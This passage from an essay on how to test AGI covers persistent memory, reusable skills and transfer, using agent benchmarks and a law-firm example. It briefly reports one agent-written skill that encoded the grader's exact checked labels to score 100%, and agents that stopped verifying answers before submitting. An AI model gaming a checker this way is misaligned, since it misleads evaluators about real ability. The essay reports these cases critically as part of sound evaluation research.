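| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, by keeping records of past attempts | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Reinforcement learning here means making the choices in above-average attempts more likely. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate a version of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback. The context row shows the best result from four methods of choosing which records to keep. The last row beats it by a margin that is small compared with the variation between runs, but adding reinforcement learning raised the average for all four methods.

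With records to draw on, the model spent less time looking things up. This was mostly useful, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. An agent that has stopped checking is less likely to notice that a client has moved. However, Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test what happens when facts change, so their results show how well a small model keeps and uses what it learned, but not how well it corrects it.

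Other results are mixed. In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), a small model that trained on its own experience and also had a short-term memory got further in a simple text game than the alternatives. The training made it worse at answering questions, so a quiz would have understated its progress. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that Mistral Large, with its weights unchanged, succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often with an external memory of past verdicts and corrections as with a fixed store of documents.

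### The dispute over outside memory

Most of these mechanisms would not count as long-term memory under the ten-part test of AGI described earlier. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) scores both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0% for long-term memory storage, which it defines as the ability to take in, consolidate and keep new information from recent experience. One of its sample questions asks the system to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

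"A Definition of AGI" describes long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness and so appears more general than it is. A long context uses short-term memory in place of long-term memory. The paper argues that this takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. It also argues that retrieval hides the lack of an updatable memory of the system's own experience. It suggests that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

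Critics reply that this fixes the result in advance. If information outside the weights doesn't count, and the weights don't change after release, a model must score zero no matter how well it serves Ms Okafor. That score reflects how the developers built the system and is poor evidence of what the system can remember.

It is also hard to say which workarounds are contortions. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses its skill with text to make up for being weak at solving problems immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which can use such reasoning, and gave it credit for the answers. The weight-adjusting module they recommend would itself be a developer's addition to the model.

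People also rely on outside aids. A lawyer who looks up an address in her diary isn't concealing a lack of intelligence, and her firm would rather she check it than trust her memory. But she knows when to open the diary and understands that a crossed-out address no longer applies. The MERIT agents with vector search often failed to recognize that stored information no longer applied. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that a memory layer can create a false impression of ability, and the fall in Memora's scores between a week and a quarter supports their doubts about long periods.

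None of this justifies banning outside memory from the test. MERIT exposed the weakness of vector search without banning anything, and it also showed that a store that overwrites old entries can work. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the small model did better with plain records in its context than with changes to its weights, but they cite another study, an adversarial test of instruction following, in which changing the weights worked better. The evidence therefore gives no reason to require either method.

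### Would a person with amnesia fail?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model without long-term storage to a person with amnesia. They warn that a system could score 90% on their whole test and still be severely limited by this one lack. But the comparison can also be used against the criterion:

1. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form new memories of facts and events, may still reason well, hold a conversation and solve an unfamiliar problem.
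2. We wouldn't conclude that she lacks general intelligence.
3. So general intelligence doesn't require persistent state.

Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that general intelligence comes in different levels and profiles, because each person excels in some areas and falls short in others, and that machines should be judged with the same flexibility. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to accept the second step.

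The person with amnesia learned a great deal before her illness, but a language model also learned a great deal before its release, so this makes the two cases more alike. The comparison is more open to the objection that amnesia need not remove all learning. Roynard cites research on patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, who couldn't form new memories of facts but could still learn new motor skills. A model with fixed weights and no store carries nothing from one session to the next. We have much less reason to trust our intuitions about a person who couldn't retain anything new, if there could be one.

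The argument still seems right about intelligence, since a model that forgets everything may have reasoned well beforehand. But AGI may mean more than general intelligence, as the critic in *Turing cycles* objected, and much of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter lasts for weeks. The person with amnesia couldn't handle Ms Okafor's account without help, however well she reasons. Persistent state is therefore necessary for AGI if the term means a system that can take over people's jobs, but not for general intelligence.

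Hendrycks and colleagues use a third standard, defining AGI as matching a well-educated adult. A person with amnesia would score below 100% on their test, and so would a blind person, because vision is one of the ten faculties it covers. Both people can have general intelligence, so it can't require a score of 100%.

Suppose the person with amnesia keeps a diary, checks it every morning, crosses out what no longer applies, and handles the account for a year without a mistake. The firm would have no reason to replace her. The job requires someone to keep and correct the information, whether in their head or on paper.

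### A criterion that leaves the design open

A test of persistent state should therefore let a system keep its information anywhere, as long as nobody edits it during the test and no part of the system exists only to pass the test. The tester should check the address on the parcel label as well as asking the system for it.

The test also has to score changed and unchanged facts separately. A system that never corrects anything would get every unchanged fact right and every changed one wrong. If half the facts changed, its average would be 50%, which would hide a complete failure to update. A system can also update too readily, so the test should include remarks that only seem to report a change. For example, Ms Okafor might spend a weekend at her sister's, or a different client with the same surname might move.

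Two further runs help to rule out other explanations. In one, the tester erases everything the system has kept since the start. The system should now fail. If it still succeeds, it could have found the address somewhere else. In the other, the tester puts the current address in the request. If the system still sends the contract to the wrong place, its problem may have nothing to do with memory.

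With those checks in place, the criterion could read:

> Over a stated period and number of sessions, the system completes at least a stated share of tasks that depend on facts from earlier sessions. It reaches that share separately for facts that stayed the same, facts that someone openly corrected or withdrew, and facts that changed only by implication. The system may store the facts in any form, but nobody repeats them or tells it to look for them during the tasks.

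## Learned skills that can be used again

An agent that always has Ms Okafor's current address may still have to work out from scratch each time how to file her papers with the court. Suppose the court's website rejects files over 10 megabytes, requires the signature page as a separate document, and shows an unhelpful error if the case number contains a space. On the first filing, the agent takes 90 steps to discover all this and get the papers accepted. If it takes another 90 steps for the next client, it hasn't learned to file papers.

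A *learned skill* is a procedure that a system acquired from its own experience and can reuse without relearning. Procedures overlap with facts. The filing procedure, for example, depends on facts such as the size limit. But to check that a system has learned a procedure, you have to see whether it can carry it out, rather than just ask, as you could for a fact. An agent might list every rule of the court's website and still submit the wrong file.

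*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes memory stores, which keep an agent's state from one session to the next, from stored skills, which keep its know-how. Without stored skills, a model often works out a long procedure from scratch each time, and the results vary.

### Code, instructions or weights

An agent can save a procedure as a program. A script that splits the file and removes spaces from the case number does the same thing on every run, and a developer can test it. But it may break when the court redesigns its website. Astra's maze programs were skills of this kind, though it wrote them for a single game.

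Written instructions are more flexible because the model can adapt them to each case, but it can also misread or ignore them.

Training can instead put the procedure into the model's weights, where it is always at hand but, like a client's address, hard to correct.

### From a first attempt to a stored skill

In the court example, learning and reusing the skill might go like this:

1. The agent attempts a filing, and the website rejects it three times before accepting it.
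2. The agent extracts a procedure from the record of that attempt. It has to leave out the false starts, and details that belong only to this case, such as Ms Okafor's case number.
3. It tests the draft on another filing, because a step that came just before the success may have had nothing to do with it.
4. It stores the procedure with a name and a short description.
5. Two months later, a lawyer asks it to "lodge the defence" for another client. The agent has to find the skill, although the request never mentions filing.
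6. It applies the procedure to the new documents.
7. When the court lowers the size limit, the agent revises the skill.

Agents can struggle to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when the researchers stopped telling agents to load the right skills, and fell again when they added distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. The skill most relevant to a task may also not be the most useful. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked published skills by their relevance to each task, and in 23% of cases a lower-ranked skill worked better than the top-ranked one.

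### From Voyager to folders of instructions

The best-known early skill library belonged to an agent that played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. *Voyager* (2023) describes how the agent stored the programs that worked as executable code. One part of the system proposed a task that suited the agent's surroundings and inventory, and another wrote JavaScript to carry it out. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), an extension of the system, a third part, the critic, checked whether the program had worked and, if not, gave feedback for the next attempt. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a simple skill could become a step in a harder one.

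In a new Minecraft world, Voyager could use its skill library on tasks it hadn't attempted before, while the rival methods struggled. It therefore completed most of the cycle without a person writing the skills. However, Minecraft has clear rules and many published guides, so the underlying model's training data may have covered much of what Voyager needed.

Most skills are now folders containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025 as *Agent Skills*. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the instructions if the skill seems relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, though some may appear in more than one collection. Of the folders they could download, 60% held a single file.

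These libraries are useful, but they don't show that agents can learn. A new employee who follows a good manual has shown that she can follow instructions, but we would need other evidence that she could have worked out the procedure herself.

### Skills written by people and by agents

An experiment that separates learning from following instructions has to test the same agent with no skills, with skills that people wrote, and with skills it wrote itself. Li and colleagues did this with 87 tasks in eight fields. The tasks include finding flood risks in river data and comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings. Most would take a specialist one to four hours, and software checks the results.

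Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. The researchers also let the agents write their own skills in three of these combinations:

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
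| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, but the size of the harm is uncertain. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, with a slightly different set of tasks and other combinations, in which the loss was only 1.3 points.

This experiment doesn't show that agents can't learn skills, because the agent skipped the first and third stages of the cycle. It was told to write a skill without solving the task, though it could look around the task's environment. A fresh session then attempted the task using that skill.

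Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In most of the Codex and Gemini runs they looked at, the agent never opened the skill. In others it followed a mistake. One self-written skill insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and converted them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The benchmark's developers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the test was partly to blame.)

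Ignoring the skills can't fully explain why agents rarely improve. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but their accuracy rarely improved.

A better test of learning is Zhong, Lu and colleagues' *SkillLearnBench* (2026). It has 20 kinds of task with 100 instances between them. For example, an agent has to fill in several court forms with different details. A model writes its skill from one instance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses that skill on all of them. Six models wrote skills by several methods:

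| Skill | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written by a model in one pass | 30.4% |
| Revised by the model after one attempt of its own | 31.1% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher that had the human-written skill | 27.5% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

The skills worked about as well on new instances as on the one the model had seen, so the model wasn't simply storing the answer to that instance. This is good evidence that a model can write a reusable procedure. But skills written after one attempt scored less than a percentage point higher than those the model wrote in a single pass, so most of the improvement came from knowledge it already had.

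This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between human-written and model-written skills. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve at least once with the human-written one. They set no such requirement for the models' skills. The human-written skills also had a practical advantage, since about a third included scripts, while at least 98% of the models' skills contained only instructions.

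Some skills fall between the two categories. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) describes a system that turns material made by people into skills an agent can use. These skills raised the average score from 45.0% to 56.8%. The system learned the procedures as a student learns from a textbook, rather than discovering them by trial and error.

### Revising a skill after it fails

The strongest evidence for learning from experience comes from *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, including all 87 from *SkillsBench*. Each agent wrote a first draft of a skill and tried the task. If it failed, it could revise the skill and try again, up to five times. It saw the checker's verdict but not the hidden tests or the expected answers.

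| Model | No skill | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 207. The first drafts made almost no difference, but revising them made a large one. A run could fail because an instruction was wrong or because the agent ignored it, so Tan and colleagues had another model label every instruction in each run as followed, not followed or not applicable. GPT-5.5 repaired 24 of its 52 initial failures on *SkillsBench* with these labels and 19 without them.

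An agent that keeps trying until it passes will sometimes pass by luck. To check for this, Tan and colleagues ran the 24 repaired tasks three more times with the final skills. On average, 86% of the repairs held, compared with 41% for a rival revision method. They also let each model attempt all the *SkillsBench* tasks five more times with the unrevised first drafts of the skills, and each model still solved 9 to 11 more tasks with the revised skills.

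With its revised skills, GPT-5.5 solved 59 of the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks, or 68%. This is close to the 66.5% it scored with human-written skills in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the agent had an advantage. It had up to six attempts and feedback on the tasks it was scored on, while the people wrote their skills independently of the benchmark. Tan and colleagues revised and tested each skill on the same task, so their results show that an agent can learn to do a particular job repeatedly, but not that it can do a new job of the same kind.

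Skills get worse when models revise them without feedback. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve human-written skills thirty times in a row without trying them out. The average pass rate on *SkillsBench* fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, and the first rewrite alone lowered it by 7.1 points. This resembles the earlier finding that notes become less useful as a model keeps condensing them. At least one agent on the market, Hermes Agent, by default edits its skills without testing them.

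### When a skill pays for itself

Cheng and colleagues define a skill's usefulness as the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it, for the same model, harness and tasks. The model and harness must stay fixed because the same skills helped some model-harness combinations and hurt others on 37% of their tasks. This difference measures learning only if the agent itself acquired the skill and the tasks are new instances of the same kind.

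The measure should also subtract the effort spent on learning. In the court example, suppose the agent spends 100 steps writing and testing its skill, which then cuts a filing from 90 steps to 50. Each use saves 40 steps, so the agent is still 20 steps behind after two uses and 20 ahead after three.

A skill may also make success more likely. If *n* is the number of uses, the net gain is

n × [V(p₁ − p₀) + (c₀ − c₁)] − L

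Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the skill, c₀ and c₁ are the steps per attempt, L is the number of steps spent learning the skill, and V is the value of a success, measured in steps. Suppose the skill saves no steps but raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and a successful filing is worth 200 steps. Each use then adds, on average, value worth 0.2 × 200 = 40 steps, and the total gain again makes up for the steps spent on learning at the third use.

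The steps counted as learning have to include those spent on failed drafts. If the agent writes three skills at 100 steps each and only one works, that skill has to make up for all 300 steps, which takes eight uses. Since V depends on who is paying, an evaluator should also publish the success rates and step counts separately.

Published results rarely allow the full calculation. Zhong and colleagues report that the average attempt took 727,000 tokens without a skill and 390,000 with one that a model had revised after its own attempt. An agent that quickly does the wrong thing also saves tokens, so tokens per success is a better measure. Dividing by the success rate gives roughly 7.1 million tokens per success without a skill, 1.3 million with the model's skill and 0.8 million with a human-written one. These figures leave out the resources used to write each skill, so they don't show how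 many times it must be used before it saves more than it took to write.

### Ruling out other explanations

As in the test of persistent state, the tester should delete the agent's skill library and run the agent again. If the score doesn't fall, the agent may be using other files it left behind while practising. For a system that learns by training, the equivalent is to restore the weights it had before practice.

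The tester should also give the agent unrelated work before the final test. Otherwise, the record of its practice may still be in the context window, and the agent might not have to retrieve the skill from memory.

Fresh instances need to differ enough that a stored answer won't work. In one *SkillsBench* task, the skill Claude wrote scored 100% and the human-written one scored zero. Claude had written its skill inside the environment used for grading, and the skill listed the exact faulty components and every label the checker would inspect. Most of that skill would be useless on another website with different faults. For the court filing, a tester could change the client, the documents and the kind of claim while keeping the court's rules the same.

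The agent without the skill should get as many attempts as the agent with it, as in Tan and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues note that part of a skill's benefit could come just from having more text in the context, so they suggest comparing the skill with irrelevant text of the same length.

A criterion for learned skill could then read:

> At the start, the system can't carry out a stated set of procedures reliably or efficiently. After a stated amount of practice, without anyone writing the procedures for it, it performs better on new instances than it does when everything it learned is removed. The improvement reaches a stated size, and its benefits outweigh the resources used for learning within a stated number of uses.

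The system may use feedback from the task, since people need it too. A tester could also allow a manual or a teacher, but should report those results separately from results achieved by trial and error.

### Does a well-read model need new skills?

Requiring a language model to learn new procedures might seem unfair, because it has already read about an enormous range of them before it starts any job. It might seem like marking down an experienced lawyer for learning little in her first week at a firm.

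In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less in fields their training covers well. A system that already succeeds 95% of the time can't gain more than five points, however good it is at learning. The criterion therefore starts with procedures the system can't yet carry out well.

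Such procedures are not hard to find. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic as a human expert's skill, without showing it that skill. They classed the parts of the expert's skill that appeared in none of the ten as expert-only. After thirty rewrites, only 23% of the expert-only parts survived, compared with 84% of the parts that appeared in all ten. Restoring the lost expert-only parts recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost through rewriting, twice as much as restoring the other lost parts. Much of the value of an expert's skill evidently lies in the parts the model wouldn't have written itself.

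A model may also have read about a method and still fail to use it. In the flood-risk task, the human-written skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, a standard method for estimating how often a river will flood. The models' training data very probably covered this method, but they passed 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it. Knowing which method a task requires is part of being able to do it, and a system can learn this from experience even when its training data contained every fact it needs.

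A better version of the objection is that a strong model can work out a procedure afresh each time in few steps. If a new model needed only 55 steps for its first court filing, a skill that cut this to 50 would save 5 steps per use. If writing the skill took 100 steps, the agent would have to use it 20 times to break even. An agent that expected only five more filings would be right not to write it, so the test should use procedures that recur often enough to be worth learning.

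## Transfer to tasks the system has not met

*Transfer* occurs when a system does a new task better or faster because of what it learned on a different one. Suppose the law firm's agent has become good at filing court papers, and a client now needs to register a house with the land registry. The registry has a different website and different forms, so the stored filing procedure won't work there. Some of what the agent learned might still help, such as checking the size limit before uploading a file.

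If the practice tasks are ordinary filings, an appeal to a higher court differs from them a little, a land registration differs more, and negotiating a lease differs most. A test of transfer should state how the final tasks differ from the practice ones, because success on similar tasks doesn't show that a system can manage very different ones.

### Many tasks without transfer

A system can do many kinds of tasks without being able to apply what it has learned to new ones. For example, a program might have a thousand modules, each trained on one kind of office work, and a switch that sends every request to the right module. It would do well on a test of all thousand kinds, but it would have to learn any new kind from scratch, because what each module has learned applies only to its own kind of work.

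A large language model is a single network, so training on one kind of text may well improve its handling of others. Its score on a broad test doesn't show whether this happened, since a system of a thousand separate modules could earn the same score. To find out, a tester has to compare how a system that learned an earlier task and one that didn't perform on a new task.

### Measuring transfer and forgetting

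Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another, make this comparison with a measure called *forward transfer*:

forward transfer = score on B after learning A and then B − score on B after learning only B

A negative result means that learning A made the system worse at B, which is *negative transfer*. Learning B can also change how well the system does A, and *backward transfer* measures this:

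backward transfer = score on A after learning B − score on A just before learning B

A negative result here means that the system has forgotten some of A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent learns three tasks in order:

| | Court filing | Land registration | Tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning court filing | 80% | | |
| After learning land registration as well | 75% | 60% | |
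| After learning tax returns as well | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| A system that learned only this task | 80% | 45% | 55% |

Earlier practice raised the agent's score on land registration by 15 points (60 − 45) and lowered its score on tax returns by 5 (50 − 55), so the average forward transfer is +5 points. By the end, its score had fallen 10 points on court filing and risen 2 on land registration, so the average backward transfer is −4 points. The average forward transfer is positive even though the agent would have done better at tax returns without the earlier tasks. Testers should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the average.

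These averages follow the formulas in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020). The backward measure comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which uses a different forward measure. That measure compares the system's score on a task before training on it with the score of an untrained network, so it measures only a head start. Published figures for forward transfer are therefore not always comparable.

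An ordinary neural network can forget almost everything it has learned when it is trained on something new. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) describes a network that learned to recognize ten kinds of small photograph, a few kinds at a time. Its accuracy on earlier kinds fell by an average of 96 points after it learned the later ones (a backward transfer of −96). When the network also rehearsed a small store of old examples, the drop was 45 points. An agent with fixed weights can't forget in this way, though new notes can still crowd out or contradict its old ones.

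### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" puts learning new things at the centre of intelligence, and ARC Prize takes its definition of AGI from it. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system got the skill. His formula, slightly simplified, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ P(C) × G / (P + E) ]

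The sum runs over the different courses of training, C, that would bring the system to the required skill. The terms work as follows:

- **Value** and **skill** are how much the tester cares about the task and the level the system has to reach.
- **P(C)** is the probability of each course of training, so an unusually lucky one counts for little.
- **G**, the generalization difficulty, measures how far the final test goes beyond the training. If the simplest program that fits the training cases also passes the test, G is zero.
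- **P**, the priors, is how much of the solution the system had before training began.
- **E**, the experience, is how much relevant information the training supplied. Information that is irrelevant, or that the system already has, doesn't count.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill at a card game. One plays a few games and then faces unfamiliar opponents, so G = 0.6, P = 0.2 and E = 0.4, and its ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The other plays millions of games that cover nearly everything in the test, so G = 0.1, P = 0.2 and E = 1.8, and its ratio is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. (E can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information many times.) In ARC Prize's words, unlimited data lets developers "buy" skill. Large amounts of data lower the ratio in two ways, by raising E and by lowering G, since the test then differs less from the training.

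Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real language model. He defines its quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can compute, and outsiders don't know the model's experience. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests, and ARC-AGI-3 applies it by counting actions in unfamiliar games.

The account is also disputable as a theory of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced surgeon who now learns slowly still seems intelligent. Her patients care about her skill, regardless of how many operations she needed to acquire it, but her ability to learn would matter to them if the hospital replaced all its instruments.

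### From one question to the next

Several recent experiments give agents a sequence of tasks and measure how much the earlier ones help with the later ones. The tasks are most alike in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), where each agent works through a series of related problems in one of six fields. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

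Every agent also attempts each problem with no memory of the others. Asawa and colleagues then calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. With their full histories, GPT-5.4 had a gain of 20.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 19.5%. GPT-5.4 had a gain of only 7.8% when it used a notepad that it kept itself.

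Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. GPT-5.4 is a partial exception in their table, because it gained just as much (20.2%) with a memory store called Mem0, although its overall score was lower. No system learned much in the epidemiology series, even though experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. Spurious correlations seem to have misled the agents.

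Answering another question about the same database is a modest kind of transfer. A better test is the first problem after the environment changes, before the agent has any feedback on the new version. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed virtually no gain on these problems. Most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task.

### From one research problem to another

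The tasks differ more from one another in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on one network of road sensors and then on another, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition, each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems. In the other, it started each problem afresh.

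Qin and colleagues scored both the final solution and the speed of the search. The search score is the best result so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, with the result counted as zero until the agent has a working solution. Suppose one agent finds its first working solution after 5 minutes and another after 20, both solutions score 80, and neither agent improves on its solution. Their final solutions are equally good, but their search scores are 80 × 25/30 ≈ 67 and 80 × 10/30 ≈ 27.

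| Model | Final score from a fresh start | Change in final score with experience | Change in search score with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |

Experience helped every agent search faster, but only Sonnet's final solutions improved much. Averaged over the five agents, experience gave a lead of 24 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 points at the end. Most of this lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or having a better one. When Qin and colleagues removed both effects, the agents with experience did slightly worse than those without. The agents had learned to get started but hadn't become better at improving a solution. Some of the head start may have come from remembering how to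 submit a file.

Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this small, but it is more than Sol's average gain of 6.1, so the smaller numbers in the table could be noise.

They also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. Agents began each forecasting problem in a fresh session. Some got "insight cards" summarizing what an agent had learned on earlier problems in the same series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final solutions about as much as the relevant ones. Comparing only relevant cards with no cards would have made this improvement look like transfer of specific lessons, when the content of those lessons apparently made little difference.

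### From one environment to another

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They had their small model work in one environment, such as the simulated laboratory, then tested it in the other three with its memory intact. Records from any of the other environments made it better at repairing code and worse at tasks in a set of apps. The study doesn't establish why, but one guess is that examples of finished jobs encouraged the model to stop exploring and submit. That would help with code repair, where it often ran out of time, and hurt in the apps, where it needed to look things up. With one run per environment for each of two methods, the study shows that distant experience can help or hurt, but not how often.

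An agent can also learn from records that other agents left. With the method in *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 52.2% of 301 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Without memory it answered 48.2%, or about 12 fewer questions. With every rival memory method, it scored lower than it did without memory.

### How earlier experience hurts

Negative transfer often begins with a lesson that was true of an earlier task. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, some very specific insight cards kept Sonnet using a type of forecasting model that suited the new data poorly. One of their series tests for this mistake directly. The agent has to find the equations behind sets of measurements. Several equations become simple once it spots a symmetry, but another lacks that symmetry, so an agent that applies the earlier lesson without checking will get that one wrong.

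*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems generally pass on past experience without checking whether its assumptions still hold. An agent that learned to press "Submit" at the end of a court filing might do the same at the land registry, where that button pays a fee and closes the application. Following the memory would be a mistake even though it is relevant and records a success.

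The problem can grow as an agent gains experience. *LifeMem* (2026) finds that unstructured memory becomes cluttered as tasks accumulate, and the agent retrieves irrelevant records. Sorting the records by type of workflow reduced this interference enough for later tasks to improve performance on earlier ones. A more sophisticated search may not be enough. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) moved memories between kinds of coding work and found that a simple similarity search did better than either asking a model to choose the most helpful memories or asking it to rewrite them for the new task, probably because it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need.

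Stronger models may also have less to gain. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest from a fresh start in Qin and colleagues' experiment, and neither improved its final solutions. Lack of room for improvement is probably not the whole explanation. Sonnet closed about a quarter of its gap to a perfect score (7.6 of 29.7 points), while Opus 5 had 20 points left to gain and its score fell. However, a perfect score may be impossible on noisy data, so the real room for improvement may have been smaller.

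### What the model has already seen

A claim of transfer depends on the final task being new to the system, and outsiders usually can't check this. Companies rarely publish all their training data, and trillions of words would be hard to search for everything that resembles a test. If an agent registers a house correctly on its first attempt, it may have transferred what it learned from court filings, or it may have read a guide to the land registry during training.

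Comparing the agent's scores with and without practice partly controls for contamination. If the agent had already read the guide, it would score high in both runs and the difference would be small, so this kind of contamination tends to hide transfer rather than falsely suggest it. Contamination is much more misleading when a company reports a single high score on a supposedly new task and calls that transfer.

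Testers can make tasks newer in several ways, each with a weakness. They can keep a test private, as ARC Prize does with some of its games. But testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, so the test stays private only if the company doesn't keep or use them. Renaming familiar material is easier. Qin and colleagues gave well-known datasets neutral names so that agents couldn't simply recall a known solution, though a model might still recognize the data itself.

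Testers can also generate tasks by program. For one of their series, Qin and colleagues created 6,000 rows of artificial data with 150 columns, then set five problems with different hidden rules that all drew on the same few columns. No model can have read the answers. But a company could still train a model on thousands of problems from the same generator, and a fresh problem would then be new only in its details. To prevent this, the testers would have to keep the generator secret or change the kinds of rule it produces.

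Testers can also use games and software that came out after training ended. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorized that challenge, but it could have read a lot about the first Slay the Spire, which it had also beaten. Its success in the sequel therefore shows, at most, transfer to a similar game. An agent with internet access could also look up advice players have posted since the game's release.

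The most thorough approach is to invent an environment whose important facts exist nowhere else. Asawa and colleagues do this with their database, where a system cannot learn from outside reading which cryptic table holds the reviews for electronics. Domain experts then check that the task is still realistic.

### Is pretraining itself transfer?

Some people think language models showed long ago that they can transfer what they learn to new tasks. A model trained to predict text can summarize a contract or find a bug, although nobody designed it for either job. On this view, the enormous training data contains the general structure of human reasoning, and a large enough model extracts it and applies it everywhere. The doubts about agents' notes would then concern only a minor kind of learning that happens after training.

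Kriuk describes this view and rejects it. He grants that large models cover a remarkable range of tasks, but he calls the result "broader narrow intelligence" because training covers more of the tasks in advance and people still do much of the adapting by choosing prompts and examples. He also complains that a language model can't change its own structure, for example by becoming a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) when a problem suits one. This complaint is weak because an agent can write a decision tree as a program and run it. Requiring the model itself to change structure would again judge the system by how it is built.

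A developer could test the disagreement directly by training two models the same way, except that one never sees computer code, and then comparing them on logic puzzles that contain no code. The difference in their scores would be forward transfer from code to logic. Outsiders can do this with small models, but only a few companies could afford it at full scale.

A large difference would show that pretraining can produce transfer, but not how well the finished model learns when it encounters something its developers didn't anticipate. In the experiments above, the benefits of such learning were unreliable. Someone who wants to hand over a job for a year needs to know how well the model learns after training, because the job will change during the year.

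The defenders of pretraining are right about one case, a system that already does well. As with learned skills, such a system has little to gain from practice, so it shouldn't fail for showing no forward transfer. If testers search hard for new tasks that it does badly and find none, they have no grounds for calling its transfer inadequate.

### A test of transfer

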